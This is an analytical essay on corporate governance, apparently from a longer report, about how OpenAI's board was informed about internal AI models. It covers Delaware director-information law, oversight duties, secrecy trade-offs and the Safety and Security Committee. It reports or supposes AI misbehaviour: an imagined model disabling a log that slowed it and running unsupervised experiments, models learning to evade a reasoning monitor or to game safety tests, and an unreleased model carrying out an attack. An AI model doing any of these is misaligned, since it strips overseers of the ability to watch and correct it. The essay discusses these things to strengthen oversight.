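Older surveys collected in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Boards Can Be Better* also found that directors relied heavily on management for information. In one, more than two-thirds of directors had no independent channel of information. In another, independent directors were less satisfied than other directors with the financial, operational and strategic information they received.

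One study suggests the opposite of Adams and Ferreira's theory. *The Importance of Directors’ Information Access*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, used private data on the risk reports that companies gave their boards. Boards with more independent directors or a non-executive chair received fuller and more frequent reports, probably because such boards have more control over the agenda and can insist on being told.

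Both findings could be true, because independent directors may be good at demanding regular reports on risks they already know about, while an executive still keeps quiet about a project the directors have never heard of. The study also found only a correlation, and companies that take risk seriously may choose both independent directors and thorough reports. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's board in 2023 was poorly set up to get information, because its chair, Brockman, was the company's president and half the directors worked there.

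### The right to inspect records

Section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets directors inspect their corporation's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, so they don't have to wait for management to offer information. The law firm Troutman's guide *Court of Chancery Reaffirms Directors' Broad Books-And-Records Inspection Rights* (2019) describes directors with such a purpose as having "virtually unfettered access". Stockholders have a much narrower right to inspect records.

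The law is so favorable to directors because they are responsible for the company and can't do their job without knowing what is going on in it. Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, applied this reasoning to a director whose colleagues had deceived him.

Jason Kalisman sat on the board of Morgans, a hotel company, and on a committee considering the company's future. In March 2013 an investment firm he had helped found announced that it would propose its own candidates for the board. Laster (2013) recounts in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* that the other directors then worked on a major deal without telling him. When Kalisman asked, the company's lawyer told him that no transaction was under consideration. Days later, on a Friday, he received notice of a board meeting the next day to approve the deal, along with eleven documents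 totaling 385 pages. More documents arrived that evening. He objected that he had not had proper notice, but the other directors approved the deal.

Kalisman sued and asked for the lawyers' advice to the board. The company argued that it could withhold the advice from him because it was confidential. Laster mostly disagreed. He reasoned that the company's lawyers worked for the whole board, so Kalisman was their client as much as the other directors were, and that a company cannot "pick and choose" which directors receive information.

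Laster listed three exceptions to a director's right to see the board's legal advice. The director may have agreed in advance to see less, the board may have openly set up a committee with its own lawyers, or the director and the company may have become such clear opponents that he can no longer expect the board's lawyers to be acting for him. The other directors could not use the last exception for the period when they were deceiving Kalisman, because he did not yet know they were his opponents.

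The company also feared that Kalisman would misuse what he learned. Laster held that such a fear is not enough to deny a director information, because a director already has a duty to keep the company's secrets and can be sued for breaking it. Concrete evidence of an improper purpose might be enough. In an earlier case, for example, a director represented a stockholder who wanted to sell its shares, and his own pay depended on the price.

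Later decisions applied the right to modern records. John Schnatter, the founder of the pizza chain Papa John's, was still a director when he demanded documents about his falling-out with the company. According to Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Addresses Directors Rights to Inspect Books and Records of Delaware Corporation*, the court held that the right can cover electronic messages and that a director should not have to sign a confidentiality agreement to see them.

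On this reading of the law, an OpenAI director who suspected in 2023 that a safety review had not happened could have demanded the review's records. The company would have had trouble refusing because the research was secret. None of the former directors has publicly described making such a formal demand. Suing their own chief executive would have been drastic, as was the decision four of them eventually made to fire him.

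The rule protects executives who sit on the board as well as the directors who oversee them. Weil, a law firm, quotes a later decision in which Laster wrote that a company may not withhold documents from a sitting director or secretly exclude that director from its deliberations. Altman and Brockman were directors too, and the other four planned the dismissal without them. If the nonprofit's own lawyers advised the four, Altman and Brockman might have had a claim to see that advice, though that doesn't mean the vote was invalid.

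Lawyers who advise companies try to keep directors' requests for information orderly. *Director Data Requests* (Sawyer, Elbaum and Croke, 2025) recommends sending them through one person, such as the general counsel, and sharing the answers with the full board. This saves time and stops management from telling different directors different things, but it also shows management what each director is looking into. The paper adds that the chair may need to coach a director who keeps making unproductive requests. At OpenAI in 2023, the chair was also the company's president, so an executive would have been advising outside directors on which questions to ask.

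### When can directors take an executive's word?

Most directors never make a formal demand and instead rely on what officers tell them. Under section 141(e) of the same Delaware statute, a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees or board committees, is generally safe from liability if the information turns out to be wrong. The protection also covers reliance on outside experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care.

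Few people would accept a part-time board seat without the rule that lets directors rely in good faith on what executives tell them, since nobody can check every number in a large company. But the rule also reduces the pressure on directors to check. If Altman told them that the DSB had approved three features of GPT-4, they could take his word without asking to see the approvals.

The independent directors could not keep relying on the CEO's word once they had good reason to doubt him. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A director who has such doubts but accepts an important assurance without checking it will struggle to claim good faith. By the fall of 2023, the independent directors had a legal reason to seek other sources, whatever one thinks of what they did next.

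Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on a report, so it doesn't cover ChatGPT's launch, about which nobody had given OpenAI's directors a report. The oversight duty governs whether they should have arranged to receive such reports.

### The oversight duty

Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that reports the company's central risks, and to pay attention to what it reports. The rule comes from a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a health-care company that had faced criminal charges over payments to doctors. According to Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, directors are disloyal if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

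The words "utterly" and "consciously" make a breach very hard to prove. Directors who run a mediocre system, or who misread an honest report, have not broken the duty. Sawyer and colleagues cite a 2017 decision in which directors met it by monitoring management's efforts to fix a problem, even if those efforts failed.

For more than twenty years, stockholders rarely succeeded with such claims. Then in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court decided Marchand v. Barnhill, a case about Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The stockholders alleged that Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety and no process that required management to report on it. The food-safety programs that managers ran did not excuse the board. Food safety was "mission critical" for the company, according to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*,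 and the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves.

The next major case followed the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX planes in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing's stockholders alleged that before the first crash no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss the subject regularly, and management had no regular process for informing it. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claims against the directors to go ahead in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Management had sometimes told the board about safety, but reports made only when management chose did not count as a system for keeping the board informed.

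At that stage a court assumes that the stockholders' allegations are true, so the decision did not establish them. Boeing settled two months later. The settlement brought the company $237.5 million and required it to create a board committee on aerospace safety, put at least three directors with relevant expertise on the board, and keep the jobs of chief executive and chair separate.

OpenAI in 2023 looks uncomfortably like the first Boeing case. Its directors complained that they had heard about launches and safety reviews by chance or not at all, but the oversight duty made it their job to ensure they got regular reports. The DSB's reviews were no substitute for those reports if, as the three-features episode suggests, the directors heard about the reviews only from Altman.

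A court would still probably not have held the OpenAI directors liable. Altman said the board discussed GPT-4's release at length, and at least one director had seen a demonstration. That shows some effort at oversight, even if the board did not have a good system for it. Few people bring such a case without a serious loss, and OpenAI suffered nothing comparable to Boeing's two plane crashes.

In January 2023 Laster ruled in a case about McDonald's that a company's officers, like its directors, owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting warning signs in their own area to their superiors or the board. An officer who knew about a missing safety review therefore could not wait for a director to ask about it. But officers are liable only if they act in bad faith, so an innocent omission would not make them liable.

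### What a good reporting system can miss

A second Boeing case shows how little the duty guarantees. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and stockholders sued again. In August 2026 the judge who had let the earlier case proceed dismissed this one, finding that the directors had received "copious reporting" on manufacturing and safety risks (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

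Boeing's new system was thorough. Directors discussed aircraft safety at every board meeting, and their safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. One type of report was meant to reach directors within 24 hours of a significant safety incident, or as soon as practicable. Employees could also report unsafe practices confidentially.

The door plug blew off anyway, and Zurn noted that much of what the directors had read was unrelated to the cause. When a risk that directors knew about in general comes true, Delaware law holds them liable only if a plaintiff shows that they saw a clear warning of illegal conduct or serious harm and ignored it in bad faith.

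This is fair to directors, who can't personally inspect every aircraft, but it means a board can meet its legal duty without learning the most important fact. Boeing's directors at least knew which aircraft the company was building. A similar system at an AI company could produce a long report on every released product and leave out a model that only the research staff used.

### Do these rules apply to a nonprofit?

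The leading cases all concern companies with stockholders. OpenAI's nonprofit has none, but the same Delaware statute governs it. Section 114 applies most of the statute, including the right to inspect records, to corporations without stock, treating their members as the stockholders and their governing body as the board. Section 141, which lets directors rely on officers' reports, has its own clause extending it to these corporations unless their founding certificate provides otherwise.

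OpenAI's structure complicates a director's right to inspect records. That right covers the corporation on whose board the director sits. In 2023 the directors sat on the nonprofit's board, but much of the company's work took place in subsidiaries. The board as a whole could surely order a subsidiary it controlled to hand over its records, but a director acting alone might first have had to argue that the nonprofit could obtain those records.

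The oversight duty comes from court decisions rather than the statute. It is part of the duty of loyalty, which nonprofit directors also owe. In Oberly v. Kirby (1991), a dispute over a charitable foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court judged the directors by the standards of corporate law instead of the stricter ones for trustees. It is therefore reasonable to expect the oversight duty to apply to a charity, although the Caremark, Blue Bell and Boeing decisions did not have to decide this. The central risks would be different for a charity, because its directors have to watch for anything that could defeat its purpose, even if it would make money.

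Nonprofit directors differ most from corporate directors in how their duties are enforced. Stockholders brought all three of those cases. The OpenAI nonprofit's only members in 2023 were its directors, who were unlikely to sue one another for poor oversight. A state attorney general can act to protect a charity, but has many charities to watch and knows even less about them than their directors do. Musk had to base his suit on his donations, and he lost because he filed too late.

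### What did the nonprofit expert say?

David Schizer, a former law dean, testified for Musk about the customary practices of nonprofits. He therefore described what well-run boards do, which can be stricter than what Delaware law requires. He told the jury that it was unacceptable for Altman to fail to give the board complete and reliable information. He also said that AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. If he is right, safety is as central to OpenAI's work as food safety was to Blue Bell's.

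Schizer had led a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees for three years, so he also knew the subject from the executive's side. But all his opinions, like his answer about GPT-4 Turbo, assumed that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, would prove certain facts. Schizer's opinion about withholding information would not apply to Altman if Altman had not withheld any.

Schizer estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case so far. At his hourly rate, that is 200 to 250 hours of work, so he had more time to study the board's conduct than each outside director officially spent overseeing the company in a year.

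On cross-examination, Microsoft's lawyer Randall Jackson pointed out that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he didn't need to understand AI to say what a nonprofit board is responsible for. That is a good answer about whether an executive should be truthful, but a less convincing one about what a board should ask to see, since someone has to know which tests and models matter.

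Jackson's main argument was about money. The nonprofit's stake in the business was worth an estimated $200 billion, and he asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more if the board had done its job. He had criticized the nonprofit for giving up valuable rights, in a 2023 deal with Microsoft and again in 2025, without properly assessing what it got in return. None of this weakens his point about information, because a charity can be very rich and still have directors who don't know what it is building.

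OpenAI called three experts of its own to rebut him, Local News Matters reported. The jury never had to choose between them.

### What if a director doesn't know that a model exists?

The right to inspect records works best for a director who already knows what to look for. In a 2016 decision involving the company NavLink, the Court of Chancery discussed which communications a director may see. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* concludes that directors should ask for what they really need, because a demand for "all communications" may include everyday messages they have no right to see. A director could have asked for Q*'s test results, but would have had no reason to without first hearing of Q*.

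The inspection cases are also about documents, such as contracts, emails and legal advice. A report on a model's test results is clearly that kind of document, but the right to read the report may not include the right to use the model. The director who spoke to Labenz believed that OpenAI would give her access to GPT-4 if she asked. If it had refused, she might have had to ask the whole board to order access.

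Adams and Ferreira recognize the same difficulty in their theory. In principle, a board could agree to punish an executive whenever he withheld something. They think this would be hard in practice, because directors spend so little time at the company that they may not know what information they need.

A director can get around part of this problem by asking a broader question that doesn't require knowing a code name, such as "What is the most capable system that anyone here has trained?" The 2023 board had an obvious reason to ask this, since it had to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Public accounts of the testimony don't show whether anyone asked it regularly. An executive or a company lawyer may give a false answer, as Kalisman's experience shows. But a lie in reply to a direct question is much harder to excuse than a failure to mention something, so asking would at least make concealment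 riskier.

An executive could also answer truthfully and still leave the director with the wrong idea. He might not count a model that was still in training, or a new version of one the board already knew about, like GPT-4 Turbo. Unless the board had defined "model" in advance, the executive would decide what counted.

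## Can secrecy justify keeping directors uninformed about internal models?

An executive may refuse to tell a director about the company's most capable system on the grounds that the information is too sensitive to share. Altman has not publicly cited secrecy to explain what the 2023 board didn't know. He has blamed misunderstandings and a launch that nobody expected to matter. But any executive with a valuable unreleased model could cite secrecy, sometimes with good reason. OpenAI, for example, had secrets worth stealing and a director who had children with the founder of a rival.

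### The case for telling directors less

To steal a large model's weights, the numbers that make it work, a thief has to copy an enormous file without anyone noticing, but a research insight can fit in a sentence. For example, "Use trial and error to train a language model to work through problems in steps" roughly describes how OpenAI made o1. Plenty of researchers had thought of something similar by 2023 but lacked evidence that it worked. A rival who learned that it did from someone inside OpenAI might have saved months of failed experiments. A director who knows such a thing still knows it when talking to another company, and could reveal it unintentionally just by steering that company away from a bad idea.

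Each extra person who knows a secret also makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee who knows it has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If *n* employees know, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. The table shows how much that chance rises when the company also tells three directors.

| Employees who know | Chance of a leak, employees only | With three directors as careful as the employees | With three directors who each have a 5 percent chance of leaking |
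|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 6.3% | 18.5% |
| 200 | 63.3% | 63.9% | 68.5% |

Telling three careful directors about a model adds almost no risk of a leak if 200 people already know, but telling three careless or conflicted directors nearly quadruples the risk if only ten do. But directors are also least likely to discover a model on their own when only a small team knows about it, so the argument for secrecy is strongest when the board depends most on management for information.

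Sharing secrets with outside directors might be riskier than sharing them with employees, because directors have other employers, investments and friends in the industry, and may read board papers on devices the company doesn't control. Anything an executive sends them in writing can also end up in court, as Altman's October 2022 email about a small model did.

Part-time directors may also misread early results. People who knew about Q* disagreed about how much it mattered, and a director who spends a few hours a week on the job and has the power to dismiss the chief executive might hear only the most alarming opinion. An executive could reasonably want to wait until the researchers agreed on what they had found before telling the board.

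### Zilis, Musk and D'Angelo

Zilis is the best evidence that leaks were a real danger. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* describes her as Musk's "liaison to OpenAI" in 2017, so the company's leaders knew about that tie well before Altman invited her to join the board in 2020.

Ruwitch reported that OpenAI's lawyers used Shivon Zilis's messages at the trial to suggest that she had kept Musk up to date after he left the board. In February 2018, days before OpenAI announced his departure, she asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing". He told her to stay close and said he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. About two months later, she emailed him about OpenAI's fundraising and its progress on an AI that could play video games, according to *How Shivon Zilis Operated as Elon Musk’s OpenAI Insider*. She was describing research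 in progress to someone who wanted to hire OpenAI's staff, but Musk was also still paying the rent on OpenAI's offices, and a major donor might expect some news.

Zilis sent these messages two years before she became a director. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, said that her relationship with Musk had put her in a position to pass him information, "which she did" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Savitt did not say when she had done so or what she had told Musk. When a lawyer asked whether funneling information to Musk was part of her job as a director, Zilis answered "Certainly not" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*). She also testified that she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with Musk once she was on the board, Local News Matters reported.

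Lopatto (2026), who watched the testimony, did not believe Zilis. In *Musk’s biggest loyalist became his biggest liability*, Lopatto concluded that Zilis's main loyalty was to Musk and that she had probably told him about the Microsoft deals she voted on. This suspicion is reasonable, but it rests on her relationship with Musk and her earlier messages. None of the messages quoted in the trial coverage shows her giving him OpenAI's secrets while she was a director.

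OpenAI has a stronger case that Zilis knew about Musk's rival company. It alleged that she learned of his plans before they were public, while she was still on the board. In her deposition, Zilis said she resigned after Altman called to say he had heard that Musk was starting a competing venture, and that she told him it was time for her to go if this was true. But in February 2023 she texted a friend that she had to resign because Musk's "effort has become well known", according to Gold's *How a mother of Elon Musk’s children became a key witness*. She seems to have resigned because other people had found out about the venture, not because she had just learned of it herself.

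The texts do not show how long she had known about Musk's plans. In January, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their new deal, and GPT-4 was still unreleased. If she already knew then, a director with close ties to a future competitor had voted on OpenAI's most important contract and could have asked for details of its best model.

When a lawyer asked Zilis whether her loyalties were divided, she said she "had an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity" (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*). That allegiance does not guarantee secrecy. OpenAI chose directors for their commitment to a mission, and such a director could sincerely believe that humanity would be better off if someone outside the company knew its secrets.

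D'Angelo had a more ordinary conflict of interest. His company, Quora, runs Poe, an app that offers chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors, so Quora was a customer of OpenAI. It also became something of a competitor in November 2023, when OpenAI announced that its users could build custom chatbots, as Poe's users already could. Advance notice of a launch or a price cut would have helped Poe more than knowledge of a training method, because Poe mainly offers other companies' models. Nobody has publicly shown that D'Angelo misused anything he learned as a director.

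### Why the board should still hear

A conflicted director is a reason to keep information from that director, but it doesn't justify leaving McCauley and Toner uninformed as well.

Directors owe the company a duty of confidentiality, which is why Laster did not accept the fear of a leak as a reason to keep Kalisman uninformed. The duty protects the company imperfectly, because the company has to discover a leak and prove it. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed a suit in which Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI had induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

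That case involved an engineer, and companies accept the same risk with every engineer they hire. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI fired three researchers around the end of September 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, explained that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but not those who tell private outsiders or the press. An employee who takes a concern to a director is probably reporting internally. If executives keep the board uninformed, worried employees have less reason to think telling a director will help and more reason to go outside the company.

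Boards already have ways to deal with conflicts of interest. Altman and Brockman, for example, did not vote on the Helion deal. To protect a secret, a director with a conflict would also have to leave the room and not receive the papers. D'Angelo could have sat out discussions of prices and launch dates that affected Poe and still helped to judge whether GPT-4 was safe. Sitting out only some discussions would have been much harder for Zilis once Musk was building a rival, because almost everything OpenAI did would have interested him. In a case like that, the director should resign or the board should remove her.

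The board considered removing Zilis in 2022, after Business Insider found out that Musk was the father of her twins. She had agreed with him to keep this confidential and had not told the other directors. Alnoor Ebrahim, a governance expert at Tufts University, said that when a director isn't sure whether she has a conflict of interest, it isn't up to her to decide. According to Luciano-Adams, Brockman testified that other directors wanted to remove her, but he and Altman voted to let her stay. "We trusted her to keep the [Musk] conflict under control," Brockman said.

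This makes it hard to defend the executives' silence about ChatGPT as a precaution against Musk. Two of them had vouched for Zilis, the director most likely to talk to him. Less than three months later, while she was still a director, Altman emailed the board about the small model, so he does not seem to have regarded the board as a security risk that fall.

OpenAI had also let dozens of outside testers, some customers and Microsoft use GPT-4 before its release. A company that trusts that many outsiders with a model can hardly cite secrecy as the reason its own directors know less about it.

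Ebrahim's point about conflicts applies to executives too. An executive who decides what is too secret for the board is also deciding which of his actions it can supervise, and he has a personal interest in that decision. Even if he were honest and always decided correctly, the directors could not distinguish him from an executive hiding a failed safety review, because both would say the information was too secret to share.

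The worry that directors will misread early results is fair, but withholding those results is a bad way to address it. OpenAI's own staff misjudged ChatGPT's popularity and were unsure how useful GPT-4 would be, yet nobody concluded that they should know less. A researcher can tell directors that a result is preliminary and that colleagues disagree about it, caveats they won't hear if they learn about the result from a rumor.

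### Six kinds of information

"Telling the board about a model" can mean anything from mentioning its name to handing over its weights. These disclosures carry such different risks that a single rule for all of them would be a mistake.

| Information | What a leak could give a rival | What the board needs |
|---|---|---|
| That the model exists | A warning of a coming release | A full list, including models still in training |
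| What it can do | Evidence that something is possible | Test results, including the worrying ones |
| Where staff use it | Little about how to build it | The main uses, and which systems the model can reach |
| What has gone wrong | Bad publicity, and sometimes a security flaw to exploit | Each serious incident, its cause if known, and the response |
| How the company trained it | The recipe | Only the facts that affect safety or legality |
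| The weights | The model itself | Who can copy them, and whether anyone has |

OpenAI's directors needed to know about every advanced model and what it could do, if only to decide whether the company had reached AGI. Sharing this information carries some risk, since even the name Q* gave outsiders a clue to OpenAI's method. But a board briefing can omit revealing code names and give test results without explaining how the model achieved them.

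A board needs to know how staff use a model internally because nobody outside the company can check, and at OpenAI the DSB's reviews apparently did not cover purely internal use. Reports of incidents are the most useful information for a board, but executives have the most reason to withhold them, since an incident usually reflects badly on someone in management. Directors don't need instructions for repeating an attack or getting around a safeguard, so the company can leave them out of what it tells the board.

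Training methods are harder to classify. The exact recipe would be valuable to a rival and of little use to most directors, who couldn't evaluate it. But some facts about training change how directors should interpret the other information they receive. If engineers trained a model to score well on the company's own safety tests, good results on those tests mean much less. The company can tell directors this without disclosing the recipe. Directors have no use for the model's weights, although the board should oversee how the company secures them.

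The former directors' main complaints about OpenAI's models concerned ChatGPT's launch, the test in India and the DSB's decisions. None of these involved training methods or model weights, so an executive could have told the directors about them without helping a competitor build anything. Secrecy could more plausibly have justified not telling the outside directors about Q*, if they were in fact not told.

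### A briefing on an imagined model

Suppose an AI company has trained a reasoning model called Linden and does not plan to release it this year. The chief scientist briefs the independent directors in person, and they take no papers home. The model and all the numbers are invented.

- Linden finished training in March and is the most capable model the company has. A larger successor is in training.
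- It solves 70 percent of a set of very hard math problems, compared with 40 percent for the company's best released model. With its safeguards off, it broke into a test network in six attempts out of ten.
- About 900 employees use it. It writes half of the research team's code, and it can start experiments overnight without anyone's approval.
- Staff have recorded four serious incidents. In one, Linden switched off a log that was slowing it down, and nobody noticed for three days. The team does not yet know why it did this.

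The chief scientist's briefing leaves out the training method and the weights. A director who repeated all of it to a rival would do some damage, because the rival would learn that a model this capable was possible and that a stronger one was coming, but the rival would still not know how to build either model.

The directors could act on what they had heard without understanding the training method. They might ask why a model that can switch off logs is allowed to run experiments unsupervised, and tell management to stop the overnight work until someone has an answer. They could also start discussing what they would need to see from the successor before staff were allowed to use it.

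The directors could still miss a lot. The company chose the tests, and someone who chose his own prompts, as Labenz did with GPT-4, might find much worse behavior. The four incidents are only the ones somebody noticed, and one of them took three days to notice. A research group might also be using a less restricted version of Linden, which the chief scientist didn't mention because he considers it the same model.

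The chief scientist's most serious omission could be how the company trained Linden. Suppose the company relies on an automatic monitor that checks Linden's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and that engineers penalized Linden during training whenever the monitor flagged something. Linden might have learned to behave better, or just to write reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag. In the second case, the figure of four incidents would be badly misleading, and the directors couldn't tell from the briefing. They should therefore ask whether the company trained Linden against the same checks it now uses to supervise it. The chief scientist can answer yes or no without revealing the training recipe.

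It would also help if he told the directors what he was withholding and why. They could then object, or ask for someone they trust to look at it. They can't do either if they don't know that anything is missing.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in a joint statement that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). These weaknesses were a much better reason for secrecy than a product launch. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

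They described no immediate threat to the public, but there are obvious reasons for secrecy, since someone who knows where the weakness lies could try to exploit it before banks, governments and websites have changed their systems. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

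The findings were also worth money. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on cryptography, plunged amid that week's warnings, while cybersecurity stocks soared. Anyone who had known about the findings since the summer could have bet on both. That is a reason to worry about informing directors with large investments, though employees and executives have investments too.

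The companies did not mention their boards in the statement. Their directors may have known for months, or the restrictions may have covered them as well. The companies publicly disclosed that unreleased models existed and roughly what they had found, while keeping the methods secret, so they could have told their directors at least that much in the summer.

This case calls for an exception to the rule that a board should see full test results. A company can normally describe what a model has done without revealing anything dangerous. Here the result itself is dangerous, because even naming the affected system would show an attacker where to look. The directors could do without the mathematics, but they would still need to know how serious the weakness was, how many people had access to the details, and what the government had asked the company to do.

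The last of these is in dispute. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarized by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The NSA has since disputed such reports, as Barrett (2026) noted in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

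If the government did make such a request, the boards had a strong claim to hear about it. Stopping a line of research at an intelligence agency's request is a decision about the company's purpose, and directors can weigh it without seeing the mathematics. The companies also decided to replace the affected cryptography in their own systems by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, and a director who didn't know about the findings would have had trouble understanding why.

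## What can OpenAI's board see now?

Since 2024, OpenAI's board has had a dedicated Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The SSC can delay a model's release, and its chair may attend meetings of the company's own board. The 2023 directors had to rely mostly on what Altman and Brockman told them. But the committee's known record mostly concerns models being prepared for public release. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of an attack on another company.

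### How the committee became independent of Altman

OpenAI announced the SSC on 28 May 2024, the day Toner gave her first long interview about the dismissal. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*, its leaders were the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. It could only make recommendations to the full board. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the other members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of security, Matt Knight. The committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's safety practices, so Altman, the chief executive, and people who worked for him were helping to review their own company.

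Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In announcing the changes, OpenAI wrote that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, the reasoning model that press reports traced back to Q*. OpenAI also publicly committed, for the first time, to telling directors about its models on a schedule. The committee would keep receiving regular reports on technical assessments of "current and future models" and would deal regularly with the company's safety and security staff, while the full board would get periodic briefings.

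The committee's position changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the plan in return for commitments (the restructuring agreements). Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half and had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

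Under the agreements, the SSC is a committee of the Foundation, not of the company it oversees. The company's directors must also ignore stockholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). They still made a difference, because a board can abolish a committee it set up itself, but OpenAI would find it much harder to break a promise to two attorneys general.

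### Which of its powers reach internal models?

The fullest public guide to the agreements is Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring who belong to two advocacy groups. It goes through OpenAI's commitments one at a time. The report, OpenAI's statements and O'Brien's account of the California agreement together give a fair idea of what the committee can demand.

| What the SSC is entitled to | Does it reach a model used only internally? |
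|---|---|
| Oversight of safety and security practices in "model development and deployment" | Yes, on a plain reading |
| Regular reports on assessments of "current and future models" | Probably, unless "future" means only models awaiting release |
| A right to approve company actions relating to safety and security | Unclear, because OpenAI has not published the terms |
| Power to require measures that reduce a risk | Probably, if the measures can apply before or without a release |
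| Power to halt a release | No |
| The chair's right to attend meetings of the company's board and see the safety information it receives | Only if that board hears about the model |

The word "development" in the agreements matters most here because it covers every model OpenAI trains, whether or not a customer ever uses it. The Deployment Safety Board, the joint body with Microsoft that reviewed GPT-4, apparently had no role until somebody wanted to release a model or build it into a product, whereas the SSC's remit begins much earlier.

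A committee can be responsible for overseeing something and still not be told about it, though. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board, but if executives don't tell that board about a research model, he won't learn of it there. He would have to ask, or someone would have to tell the committee separately.

The approval right could matter most, because it might give the committee a say over internal models before anything goes wrong. It would do so if "actions relating to safety and security" include letting staff use a new model or testing one with its safeguards off, but not if the phrase covers only releases and formal policies. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the contract that creates the right, and little in such a contract would help a competitor train a model.

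### Two frameworks, one of them legally binding

OpenAI's own rules are more explicit about internal models. The older set is the *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025. It defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches the "Critical" level, it promises safeguards during development as well, "irrespective of deployment plans". According to Not For Private Gain, the framework also covers models that OpenAI deploys internally.

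Under the framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group judges how capable a model is and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC oversees those decisions. The committee can therefore catch a bad decision only if the advisory group has first assessed the model.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first. On their reading, it applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally. It also leaves out the commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research.

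OpenAI has not withdrawn the older promises. It wrote in the new framework that the two documents together describe its practices, and that it would keep using the Preparedness Framework, including where those rules go beyond the law. But under SB 53, a developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its published framework. If the law applies only to the newer document, as the critics seem to assume, then OpenAI's enforceable promises mainly cover external models, and its promises about internal models are mostly voluntary. That would be understandable for a company trying to limit its legal exposure, but it would leave the SSC as the main check on the voluntary promises.

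The Preparedness Framework is also out of date. It predates the restructuring, so it does not mention the committee's power to require safeguards. OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but designated a model called Astra as critical in cybersecurity without doing so. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused two weeks of training on models meant for deployment, kept its largest planned run on hold, and suspended much of its other work on Astra until it could meet a stricter security standard. Not For Private Gain says the largest run restarted on 28 August.

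The pause shows that OpenAI can stop work on an unreleased model when it wants to. The public doesn't know whether the SSC ordered the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards. If the committee ordered it, its power over development is real, but if management simply informed the committee, nobody has yet tested that power in public.

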